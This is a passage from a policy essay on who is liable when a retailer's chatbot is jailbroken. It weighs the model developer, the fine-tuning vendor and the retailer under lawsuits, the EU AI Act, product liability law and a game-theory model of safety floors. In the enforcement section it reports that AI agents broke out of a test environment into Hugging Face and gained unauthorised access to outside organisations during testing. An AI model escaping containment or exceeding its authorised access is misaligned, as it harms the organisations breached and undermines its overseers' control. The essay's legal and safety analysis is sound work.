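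Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, which required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Conway allowed this claim too, partly because Google had allegedly tailored its services to the company, unlike the services Twitter offers the general public. Standard API access is closer to Twitter's services, so this claim would probably fail against an ordinary model developer.

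### Lawsuits over another company's app

A lawsuit from March 2026 is closer to the retailer's situation. Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexually explicit images made from their photographs. WPLN reported that the perpetrator used an app that allegedly relied on xAI's model, rather than xAI's own chatbot, Grok. The plaintiffs call the app a "cut-out or middleman" in their complaint, according to Fortune (2026). The law firm Lieff Cabraser says xAI allegedly produced the images on its own servers at the request of the app's customers and profited from licensing the model.

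If that is true, the app's separate ownership is a weak defence. A company that runs the model itself can check each request and answer, which it couldn't do if it had only published the weights. The plaintiffs also allege that xAI knew what the model could produce and released it anyway. They argue that no current method can allow explicit images of adults while completely blocking those of children. If they are right, the harm resulted from what xAI chose to allow, so the lawsuit may be of little help in deciding whether a developer is responsible when an attacker defeats its safeguards.

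No court appears to have ruled on the claim that xAI is liable as a supplier. Michigan Public (2026) reported that in July 2026 the suit also included a Wyoming woman whose stepfather had allegedly used Grok itself. In her claim, xAI is both the developer and the business that deployed the chatbot.

Lawsuits over a developer's own chatbot are much more common. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026, and by then more than 20 lawsuits were pending against the company (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). In one week in October, eight more states and five private plaintiffs brought claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These cases may settle questions that also matter to suppliers. Google, for example, argues that a chatbot's changing outputs aren't a suitable subject for product liability at all (Mealey's,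 2026, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*). If courts accept that, claims against suppliers will become much harder to make.

### What the AI Act requires of developers

Kokalari is right that the AI Act already regulates model developers. Its rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, although Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

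Article 53 requires developers to prepare two sets of documents. The first is for companies, such as the retailer, that want to build the model into their own systems. It must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and help them meet their own duties under the Act. It includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input formats and kinds of training data. Developers must give the second set, on request, to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. This set also describes how the developer tested the model and the results.

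The test results would be the most useful part of the documentation for a retailer worried about jailbreaks, but Article 53 doesn't expressly entitle the retailer to them. The developer can also withhold trade secrets. It normally doesn't have to prepare either set of documentation if it publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable and widely used that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must:

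- test the model, including by attacking it, and document the tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattack.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes in more detail how developers can comply. Signing is voluntary, and developers can show compliance in other ways. Signatories promise to answer downstream companies' requests for further information they need, ordinarily within 14 days. For models with systemic risk, they also promise safeguards that withstand attacks, including jailbreaking. The Code suggests filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and releasing the model in stages.

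This is the AI Act regime's most direct treatment of jailbreaks for developers, but it would do little to help the retailer. The Code focuses on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. A developer could meet those commitments even if its model were fairly easy to jailbreak into giving bad advice about a patio heater.

The reporting duty could cover the burn if it were serious enough. Signatories promise to submit an initial report within 15 days of learning that their model was involved in serious harm to someone's health. But the developer may not learn of the accident unless the retailer tells it.

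Under Article 89, a company that builds a model into its own system has the right to complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken the Act. The retailer would have to identify the rule and explain why it thinks the developer breached it. That is difficult without seeing the developer's tests, though a complaint about missing or useless documentation is much easier.

Even a successful complaint wouldn't bring the retailer or its customer any money. The developer owes most of these duties to a regulator, and any fine goes to public funds. If the AI Office found that a developer had neglected its testing, a claimant could try to use the finding as evidence, but she would have to sue under another law, such as negligence or product liability.

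### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to models from developers, order them to reduce risks, and fine them. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before then, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative and thinks the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened a channel through which downstream companies, such as the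 retailer, can report problems.

The first major dispute is about AI agents that hacked other organisations during testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3 per cent of yearly sales.

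The companies' best defence may be that the EU AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. It is also uncertain whether companies must report such incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

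The research exemption wouldn't help the developer in the retailer's case, because the model was already on the market. But the dispute shows what the AI Office is concentrating on. Its evaluation team is small and has incidents of this size to investigate, so it is unlikely to spend much time on false refunds at a garden shop.

Supervision is also split when the model and the chatbot come from different companies. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The AI Office therefore supervises both ChatGPT and its underlying model. A national authority normally supervises the retailer's chatbot, while the AI Office supervises the model it runs on.

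This split makes it harder to find out whose weakness an attacker exploited. The national authority can examine the retailer's instructions and filters, but the developer, and perhaps the AI Office, holds the model's test results. Some countries have also been slow to set up their side of the supervision. After the Omnibus passed, the Future of Privacy Forum counted only five member states that had given unqualified notice of their main contact authority, and three more whose notices depended on a final national decision.

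### Proposals in the US Congress

The AI LEAD Act comes closest to making the developer responsible by default. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. State attorneys general could also sue.

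Under the bill, a deploying business would be liable as a developer mainly if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The retailer would have a good argument that it did neither, since it only wrote a system prompt and connected some tools. The vendor that fine-tuned the model would have a weaker argument. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

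In autumn 2026 senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models when someone misuses them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by AI agents, among other harms. A rule about misuse fits jailbreaks better than one about defects, because the claimant wouldn't have to argue over whether a jailbroken model was defective. But the senators also want users to be liable, so the retailer could be liable alongside the developer.

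### What a developer can foresee

Developers object that they can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. The same model may write poems, sort invoices and answer questions about gas heaters, and the developer may never have heard of this retailer. They argue that it would be unfair to make the developer pay for an accident it could not have foreseen.

A defendant can normally be negligent without having foreseen the exact accident. In the Garcia case, Conway applied a Florida rule that a duty arises when an activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and the defendant is in a position to control that risk. A developer that sells a model for customer service can foresee that people will ask about gas, medicines and electricity, and that some will try to get past its safeguards, even if it never thought of patio heaters. The Omnibus's ban on certain sexual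 images is similar. Orrick explains that the ban can apply to a system not designed to make such images if they are reasonably foreseeable and people can reproduce them because the system lacks reasonable and effective safeguards.

The objection is stronger when the developer can't control the risk. The developer can't lower the retailer's refund limit or restrict the chatbot's access to customer records. If the developer had to pay for those losses, the retailer would also have less reason to take precautions such as a €50 refund limit. The developer might then charge everyone more, or refuse to supply small businesses whose set-ups it can't inspect.

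Makers of ordinary components don't know every way their products will be used, so they specify limits. A company that makes gas valves, for example, states the pressure that its valve can take. If a heater's maker exceeds that pressure and causes an accident, the heater's maker is probably at fault. General-purpose models rarely come with such clear limits. A developer that advertises its model for almost any task can hardly call customer service an unforeseen use. It has a much better defence if it has told businesses plainly that a certain share of attacks succeed on questions about gas, and that they should send such questions to a person. A long list of forbidden uses in the small print deserves less weight, especially if the developer knows that its customers ignore it.

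The developer should therefore be held responsible for dangerous text that its model produces in foreseeable kinds of conversation, if reasonable training or testing would have prevented it. That covers the burn, but not most of the stolen refunds or a badly designed connection to customer records. The developer may have a defence even for the burn if its records show that the original model refused the same attack, because the likely cause would then be the vendor's fine-tuning.

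## The case for holding whoever modified the model responsible

If the original model refused the attack that later worked on the retailer's chatbot, it makes the most sense to hold the vendor responsible for the burn.

The developer could not have tested the version the customer used, because that version didn't exist until the vendor made it. Similarly, if a workshop widens the opening of a gas valve, the valve maker's pressure tests no longer apply, and few people would blame the maker for a leak.

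The vendor can't excuse itself by saying it changed the model very little. Like Williams and colleagues, Hacker and Holweg warn in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that even small amounts of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

The vendor was also better placed to foresee the accident. Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier's risks may be easier to foresee than a developer's, because many modifications are for a single field. The vendor trained its version on a garden shop's conversations, which are full of questions about patio heaters. It could have asked the model the same 500 questions about gas, flames and electricity before and after fine-tuning, and held the product back if the answers got worse. The retailer can't make that comparison because it has only the finished chatbot.

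This argument covers only harm that the modification caused. It gives no reason to hold the vendor responsible for a weakness already in the model or a refund limit the retailer chose.

### The one-third threshold

The AI Act says that companies may modify general-purpose models into new ones, but it doesn't say when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much computing power as the original model's training.

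A modifier may not know how much computing the original took, and may be unable to estimate it. The guidelines then replace the threshold with a fixed number of arithmetic operations:

- about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, if the original is a model with systemic risk (a third of the 10<sup>25</sup> at which the Act presumes systemic risk);
- about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, for any other general-purpose model (a third of the 10<sup>23</sup> at which the Commission generally considers a model general-purpose).

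The Commission also gives a formula for estimating the computing behind many language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training program works out how to correct it.

Suppose the vendor starts from a model with 70 billion parameters, which the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about 6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The vendor fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, which might be 20,000 support conversations of 500 tokens each. That takes about 6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>7</sup> = 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. The vendor would need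 5 trillion tokens of support conversations to cross it.

The fallback threshold wouldn't change the result. If the vendor couldn't estimate the original figure and the model had no systemic risk, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, still about 8,000 times more than the vendor used. Oddly, the threshold based on the true figure is 63 times higher, so a modifier that knows less about this model faces a stricter rule.

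A company that does cross the threshold takes on limited duties. It has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and comply with Article 55, including its requirements on testing and incident reporting.

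### What a compute test misses

The threshold works for a company that takes a published model and trains it on trillions more tokens. After that much new data, the original documentation no longer describes the model well, and the Commission thinks the original developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen the change in systemic risk. The rule is also predictable, because a company can calculate whether it will reach the threshold before it starts training. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold, but expects more to do so as companies use more computing power on them.

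But the amount of computing is a poor measure of what happened to the safeguards. Training on ten million tokens could leave them intact or damage them badly, and the computing total would be the same either way. Changing a system prompt or a filter requires no training. A company could cross the threshold by teaching a model Finnish without making it any easier to jailbreak.

The guidelines call the computing threshold an "indicative criterion" and require a case-by-case assessment, so a smaller modification could in principle still count. In its Q&A, however, the European Commission presents the one-third figure almost as the test itself and says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". Even a flexible reading wouldn't obviously cover the vendor, because a model that now gives dangerous advice about heaters is no more general or capable than before, and the danger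 is far too small to be a systemic risk.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) identifies two further gaps in the guidelines. They leave unclear whether several small modifications count together, and who must keep the model's documentation up to date when a modification falls below the threshold. Orrick thinks the duty implicitly stays with the original developer unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require a modifier to tell the developer what it changed, so the developer could be responsible for documenting changes it doesn't know about.

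The Omnibus doesn't seem to have closed these gaps. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no new test for modifiers among the changes. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that newer answers from the AI Office make the division of duties depend on operational control as well as the level of modification. That is sensible, but it doesn't give the vendor a clear threshold.

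### Adding a scan of consequences

Hacker and Holweg, a law professor and a professor of operations management, responded to the Commission's draft by proposing to keep its one-third threshold and add a second test.

Hacker and Holweg begin with a gap in the Act. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its provider, but this rule doesn't cover general-purpose models. If someone fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech and doesn't count as a provider, nobody has to assess the resulting model, because the original developer didn't make the change. Hacker and Holweg therefore extend the rule to models by analogy. They rely on a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, which says that a provider's obligations after fine-tuning should be limited to the fine-tuning.

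Under their test, a modifier that crosses the compute threshold normally becomes a provider. A modifier below the threshold must still carry out a consequence scan to work out how the change could cause harm and to whom. The scan is based on failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. If the scan shows that the modification created a major risk, the modifier becomes a provider however little compute it used.

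They considered a stricter rule, which would treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests showed that its risks had not materially changed. They think this fits the Act's logic, but would be too much work for many small companies. Their own test leads to these results:

| Change | Usual classification | Reason or exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New system prompt, or a custom chatbot built from prompts and documents | Insubstantial | Substantial if it introduces a major risk, for example by asking for hate speech |
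| Documents for the model to look up when it answers | Insubstantial | Possibly substantial if the documents are highly sensitive, such as nuclear safety data |
| Light fine-tuning | Insubstantial | Substantial if the scan finds a major new risk |
| Fine-tuning on biased or risky data | Substantial | Even a small amount can create new risks |
| Large-scale retraining | Substantial | It has a broad effect on the model's behaviour |
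| Training on people's or another AI's ratings of answers | Substantial | It changes how the model weighs competing aims; tests may show that the risks are unchanged |
| Changing parameters to remove safeguards | Substantial | Little computing can have a large effect |
| Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one | New model | The smaller model may behave differently and carry different risks |

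These duties normally wouldn't apply to the retailer, which wrote a system prompt and connected its documents. An attacker who types a jailbreak into the chatbot isn't a modifier in this sense either, because the model's parameters don't change.

The vendor's fine-tuning is harder to classify. A scan would catch a dataset full of hate speech. But old conversations about deliveries and lamp returns look harmless, and Hacker and Holweg say that well-curated industrial data generally raises no major concerns. They also argue that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model in unexpected ways. A vendor could therefore do an honest scan on paper, find nothing worrying, and still sell a model with damaged safeguards. Only tests of the fine-tuned model would reveal the damage, and the scan was meant to spare small companies much of that testing.

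A company may still be to blame even if its modification is found to be insubstantial. In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a factory chatbot looks up an outdated maintenance manual and gives advice that injures a worker. They wouldn't treat the company that set it up as a model provider, because the fault is in the choice of documents and the tests required of model providers might not find it. But they think the company would quite clearly be liable under ordinary liability law. A retailer that gives its chatbot the wrong heater manual could be liable in the same way.

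### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

For a harmed customer, Article 8(2) of the Product Liability Directive matters more than who has to write the model's documentation. It can make whoever substantially modifies a product liable as a manufacturer. A substantial modification also restarts the period after which claims expire.

Under Article 4(18) of the directive, a modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in the product safety rules that apply. If those rules contain no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changed the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also created a new hazard or increased the risk.

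Two EU laws could supply the threshold. The General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products, has a test similar to the directive's. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act should apply instead because it is the more specific law for AI. Its definition of substantial modification would then apply to both regulation and liability. Any company that became a new provider through a substantial modification would also become a new manufacturer if it met the other conditions of Article 8(2).

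Using one definition for both laws would be convenient, but it is Hacker and Holweg's interpretation, not settled law. The AI Act defines substantial modification for AI systems, so they already rely on an analogy to apply the definition to models. They acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether modifying a model makes a company its provider. The Commission's guidelines also state that they don't apply to other EU laws, including those on liability.

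The choice of test could decide whether the vendor is liable under Article 8(2). If a court applied the guidelines' one-third threshold to the directive, the vendor's computing would fall below it by a factor of 500,000. Under the directive's own test, weaker refusals on questions about gas could well count as an unforeseen increase in risk. The result under Hacker and Holweg's version would depend on what the consequence scan found or should have found. A test based on risk seems better for an injury claim, because the pain of a burn doesn't depend on how much computing the vendor used.

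Article 11(1)(g) gives the modifier a defence if it proves that the defect is in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. This is easy to apply to a heater, where a workshop that replaced the valve isn't liable for a cracked gas hose. But a model has no separate part that deals with heaters, and fine-tuning can change parameters throughout it. A court would probably have to ask instead whether the original model failed in the same way when given the same input.

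Article 8(2) may not matter much for many vendors. A vendor that sells its own support software is arguably the manufacturer of that software, and the model is a component of it. The customer could then claim against the vendor for a defect in the software, even if the fine-tuning did not substantially change the model. Article 8(2) matters more when a company changes a model and supplies only the changed model.

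The directive also leaves negligence law in place. Hacker and Holweg argue that national law requires anyone who customises a model to take reasonable precautions, whatever their status under the AI Act or the directive. They add that in some countries, including Germany, a victim may be able to sue over a breach of the AI Act, because the Act protects individuals as well as the public. That would help the burned customer only if the breach had caused her injury, and a missing training-data summary, for example, would not have caused it.

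### Proposals to regulate modifiers

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI describe three ways governments could try to prevent harm from modified models. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, for example by requiring them to test modified models and report incidents. This would let a regulator act against the company that caused the problem. They could also make developers guard against dangerous modifications by checking who their customers are, restricting what those customers can change, and leaving a safety margin in their own tests. Or they could pass no new rules, and instead publish voluntary guidance or clarify how negligence law applies.

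Williams and colleagues are cautious about regulating modifiers directly, partly because regulators would struggle to supervise thousands of them. Good safety assessments also need experts, who are already scarce. A multinational could absorb the cost of compliance, but a start-up might leave the market, which would make the largest companies even stronger. Modifiers may also be unable to find or repair the damage they cause. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modification had led to harm, although they note that this may be because the link is hard to prove.

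Regulating only developers has its own problems. A developer could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the rules forbid the parent company to do. Developers might also ban useful modifications or monitor their customers so closely that they violate their privacy. Negligence law avoids much of the problem because it applies only after someone suffers harm, but victims often know too little about a model to prove that anyone was careless.

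Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance, and requiring developers to take likely modifications into account whenever governments regulate them. Governments should then watch for harm and be ready to regulate a small group of modifiers. A modifier would belong to this group only if the original model was already regulated, and if the modifier either:

- significantly changed the safeguards, intentionally or knowingly; or
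- had another reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer, much greater capability in a dangerous field, or a large amount of computing.

These modifiers would have to register and show that their changes hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level, or that they had reduced the risk by other means. This is reasonable for someone who deliberately strips the safeguards from a powerful model. It probably wouldn't cover the vendor, which damaged the safeguards by accident and had no warning from the developer. The proposal is mainly about dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so it would leave bad advice about a patio heater to liability law.

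### Fine-tuning as a service

When the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, it has access to the modified model, contrary to the first premise of the case against the vendor. The vendor uploads its conversations, and the developer trains the model on its own computers and keeps the result. The developer can inspect the data, test the modified model and refuse to run it.

The Commission's guidelines say that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the developer or its customer modified the model, and give fine-tuning through an API as an example. If the developer counts as the one who made the change, the fine-tuned version is a later stage of the developer's own model, and the customer doesn't become a new provider, however much computing the fine-tuning took.

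The Product Liability Directive could lead to a similar result. Article 8(2) applies only to modifications outside the original manufacturer's control, and a modification counts as within that control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it. A developer that charged for the fine-tuning would find it hard to deny that it consented. Under Article 11(2), a developer that consented can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after it first put the model on the market.

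Screening also costs developers little, because they can run the same automatic safety test on every fine-tuned model. According to Williams and colleagues, many developers say they already monitor what their customers do, and some limit how much fine-tuning a customer can do.

But Williams and colleagues warn that some customers will find ways around screening. The developer may also not know where the vendor will use the model, so its standard test could include many questions about explosives and none about gas heaters. If the fine-tuned model fails the standard test and the developer runs it anyway, the developer should bear most of the blame. The vendor deserves more of the blame if the model passes that test but fails on questions that anyone selling to garden shops would think to ask. In many cases both companies could have found the problem, and neither should be excused just because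 the other could have found it too.

### Open-weight models

If the vendor downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on its own computers, the original argument applies, because the developer sees neither the training data nor the fine-tuned model. The vendor can keep a copy of the original model and run the same tests on both versions.

This doesn't clear the developer completely. It published the weights knowing that people would change them, and Hacker and Holweg note that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alterations or to warn about them. However, there is a limit to what the developer can reasonably do. Williams and colleagues say that many of the controls they discuss are impractical for open models. The developer can still publish its safety tests, explain which kinds of fine-tuning are likely to weaken the safeguards, and tell modifiers to repeat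 the tests afterwards. A vendor that ignored such a warning would have a very weak defence against a negligence claim.

The developer could also use its licence to restrict modifications, but that wouldn't stop people who ignore the licence, and strict terms may lose the developer the AI Act's exemption for free and open-source models. Orrick notes that the Commission allows proportionate safety terms but doesn't define exactly which ones qualify.

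It can also be hard to find out who modified an open model. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote their paper, and many of them seemed to be modified versions of others. The retailer's vendor might have started from a model that a stranger had fine-tuned, perhaps from another stranger's version. The burned customer can't collect compensation from someone she can't identify, but she can collect it from the vendor, which chose that version instead of the original and could have tested it before selling it to the retailer.

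## The case for binding every company in the chain

Even if the vendor's fine-tuning caused the burn, each of the other companies might have prevented it. The developer could have warned that fine-tuning weakens the safeguards, and the retailer could have sent questions about gas to a person. The vendor could have repeated the safety tests. None of them could easily have taken the others' precautions. If a rule exempts one company, that company has less reason to take its own precaution, and perhaps nobody else can take it instead.

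Benjamin Laufer of Cornell Tech makes this argument in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* The article's example is software that summarises doctors' notes. The model developer decides on training, general testing and documentation, while the medical software company handles clinical checks, human review and error monitoring. Laufer compares a rule that binds only the software company to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. Suppliers might then relax their own checks because they know the restaurants must do a final inspection.

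*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) also advises policymakers to use constraints across the wider AI ecosystem when they regulate general-purpose AI.

### When one careful company is enough

The idea of the least-cost avoider comes largely from *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) by the law professor Guido Calabresi, who argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and avoiding them. Holding only the least-cost avoider liable works less well when several people need to be careful. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell distinguished between accidents that only the injurer can prevent and accidents where the victim's care matters too. If drivers had to pay in full for every collision with a cyclist, however badly the cyclist rode, cyclists would have less financial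 reason to ride carefully. The same problem can arise between two companies when only one is liable.

Suppose attacks on the retailer's chatbot would cause €100,000 of false refunds and €100,000 of harm from burns a year if nobody took precautions. For each kind of loss, the retailer can take a precaution for €10,000 and the developer can take one for €20,000. The totals below add the cost of the precautions to the remaining harm.

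| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Refund losses left | Refund total | Burn losses left | Burn total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | €0 | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Retailer | €10,000 | €10,000 | €20,000 | €60,000 | €70,000 |
| Developer | €20,000 | €40,000 | €60,000 | €50,000 | €70,000 |
| Both | €30,000 | €8,000 | €38,000 | €5,000 | €35,000 |

Making the retailer liable is enough for the refunds. The retailer will set a refund limit, and the total falls to €20,000. Getting the developer to act as well would cost another €20,000 and prevent only €2,000 of harm.

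For the burns, the cheapest result requires both precautions. If only the retailer is liable, it spends €10,000 and the developer spends nothing, so the total is €70,000. The total is the same if only the developer is liable. But if each company has to pay whenever it skips its precaution, both will take precautions. The developer would rather spend €20,000 than pay for €60,000 of burns, and the retailer would rather spend €10,000 than pay for €50,000.

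The law can bind both companies without splitting every loss between them. Suppose the developer's precaution against burns costs €40,000 instead. It is still worth taking, because it prevents €55,000 of harm once the retailer has acted. But if the companies share all losses equally, the precaution saves the developer only €27,500, so the developer won't take it. A negligence rule gives the developer a better reason to act, because skipping the precaution could make it liable for the whole €60,000.

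### A game between two companies

A developer that faces no rule may even cut back on safety work it was already doing. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026, in the journal PNAS) studies this possibility with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do.

Their game has a "generalist", which is the model developer, and a "domain specialist", which adapts the model to one field. In the retailer's case, the vendor fits the second role best, although the retailer also adds safety measures of its own. The game has four steps:

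1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer invests in the model's performance and safety, or stays out of the market.
3. The specialist sees what the developer has done, then adds to the performance and safety, or stays out.
4. The finished product earns revenue, which the two companies share.

Performance means how well the product does its job. Safety means investment that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as filters or training against harmful answers. Each company wants to maximise its share of the revenue minus its own investment costs. If either company declines to take part, both earn nothing.

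An earlier version, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, includes a simpler game in which the companies invest only in safety. The developer brings the model to safety level β<sub>0</sub>, and the specialist raises it to β<sub>1</sub>. Their profits are:

developer's profit = δrβ<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>0</sub>β<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup>

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>1</sub>(β<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

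Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> set how expensive safety is for each company. Cost rises with the square of investment, so doubling the investment quadruples its cost.

The specialist moves last, so solving the game starts with its choice. Without a floor, it adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which happens at (1 − δ)r/2c<sub>1</sub> however much the developer invested. The developer knows this and, by the same reasoning, invests δr/2c<sub>0</sub>.

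If r, c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.25<sup>2</sup> = 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

### How a weak floor backfires

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The rule seems harmless because the product is already at 0.50.

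But the rule makes investing nothing more profitable for the developer. Before the rule, if the developer had invested nothing, the specialist would still have added only 0.25, leaving the product at 0.25 and cutting the developer's profit to 0.125. Under the rule, the specialist has to bring the product up to 0.49 or leave the market. It complies because it still makes a tiny profit. The developer invests nothing, receives half the revenue and raises its profit to 0.245.

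The developer has cut safety by 0.25 and the specialist has raised it by only 0.24, so the product is slightly less safe than it was with no rule. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. It can happen only when the floor is weak, which they define as at or below the level of safety the companies would have reached without regulation.

Safety can fall further than in this example. With the same numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 makes it profitable for the developer to withdraw, and the product is then only as safe as the floor requires. A floor just above 0.375 leaves the product about a quarter less safe than it would be with no rule. If the floor is below 0.375, neither company changes its behavior.

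In the proof by Laufer and colleagues that uses the 0.49 floor, renegotiating revenue shares does not protect the specialist. The companies agree on shares after they learn of the rule, and they choose the split that gives the highest combined profit. The developer ends up with 87.75 per cent of the revenue and invests 0.245. The specialist's profit falls to zero, and the product is still at 0.49.

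Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this type, where costs rise with the square of investment, some weak floor will backfire if both companies would invest in performance and safety without regulation. A floor that binds only the developer never backfires. In their simulations with negotiated shares, however, backfiring occurred only for a narrow range of floors and reduced safety modestly, while a wider range of floors made both companies better off.

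### When floors on both companies help

In the second worked case from the 2025 version, the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1. Each company contributes 0.5. The product is twice as safe as it would be with no rule, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

Floors on both companies limit their choices but let them earn more, because each knows the other has to contribute. Without a regulator, they could agree to contribute 0.5 each, but the specialist would break the agreement. Once the developer has invested 0.5, the specialist earns 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.25 if it keeps its promise. The developer would foresee this and never invest the extra amount.

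The same equations, still with an equal revenue split, allow a comparison of several rules:

| Rule | Developer contributes | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
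| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict floor on the specialist alone makes the product as safe as floors on both companies. The developer still has to contribute something, because otherwise the specialist would leave the market. So the case for binding both companies, at least in this simple game, is partly about how they split the cost. Under the strict floor, the specialist does most of the safety work and earns nothing, so any unexpected expense would drive it out of business. Binding both also lowers the total cost, because costs rise steeply for a company that does most of the work itself.

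Setting minimum safety levels for both companies doesn't always benefit them both. If the minimums are too high, one company stays out and there is no product. Laufer and colleagues prove that minimums slightly above the levels the companies would choose without regulation benefit both, provided that work on safety and work on performance don't affect each other's cost too strongly. If safety work makes performance much cheaper, for example, the companies may already have enough reason to invest in both safety and performance.

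### What the game leaves out

Laufer and colleagues say their results show what can happen, and they do not claim to have measured the effects of any real law. Several of their simplifications matter for a jailbroken chatbot.

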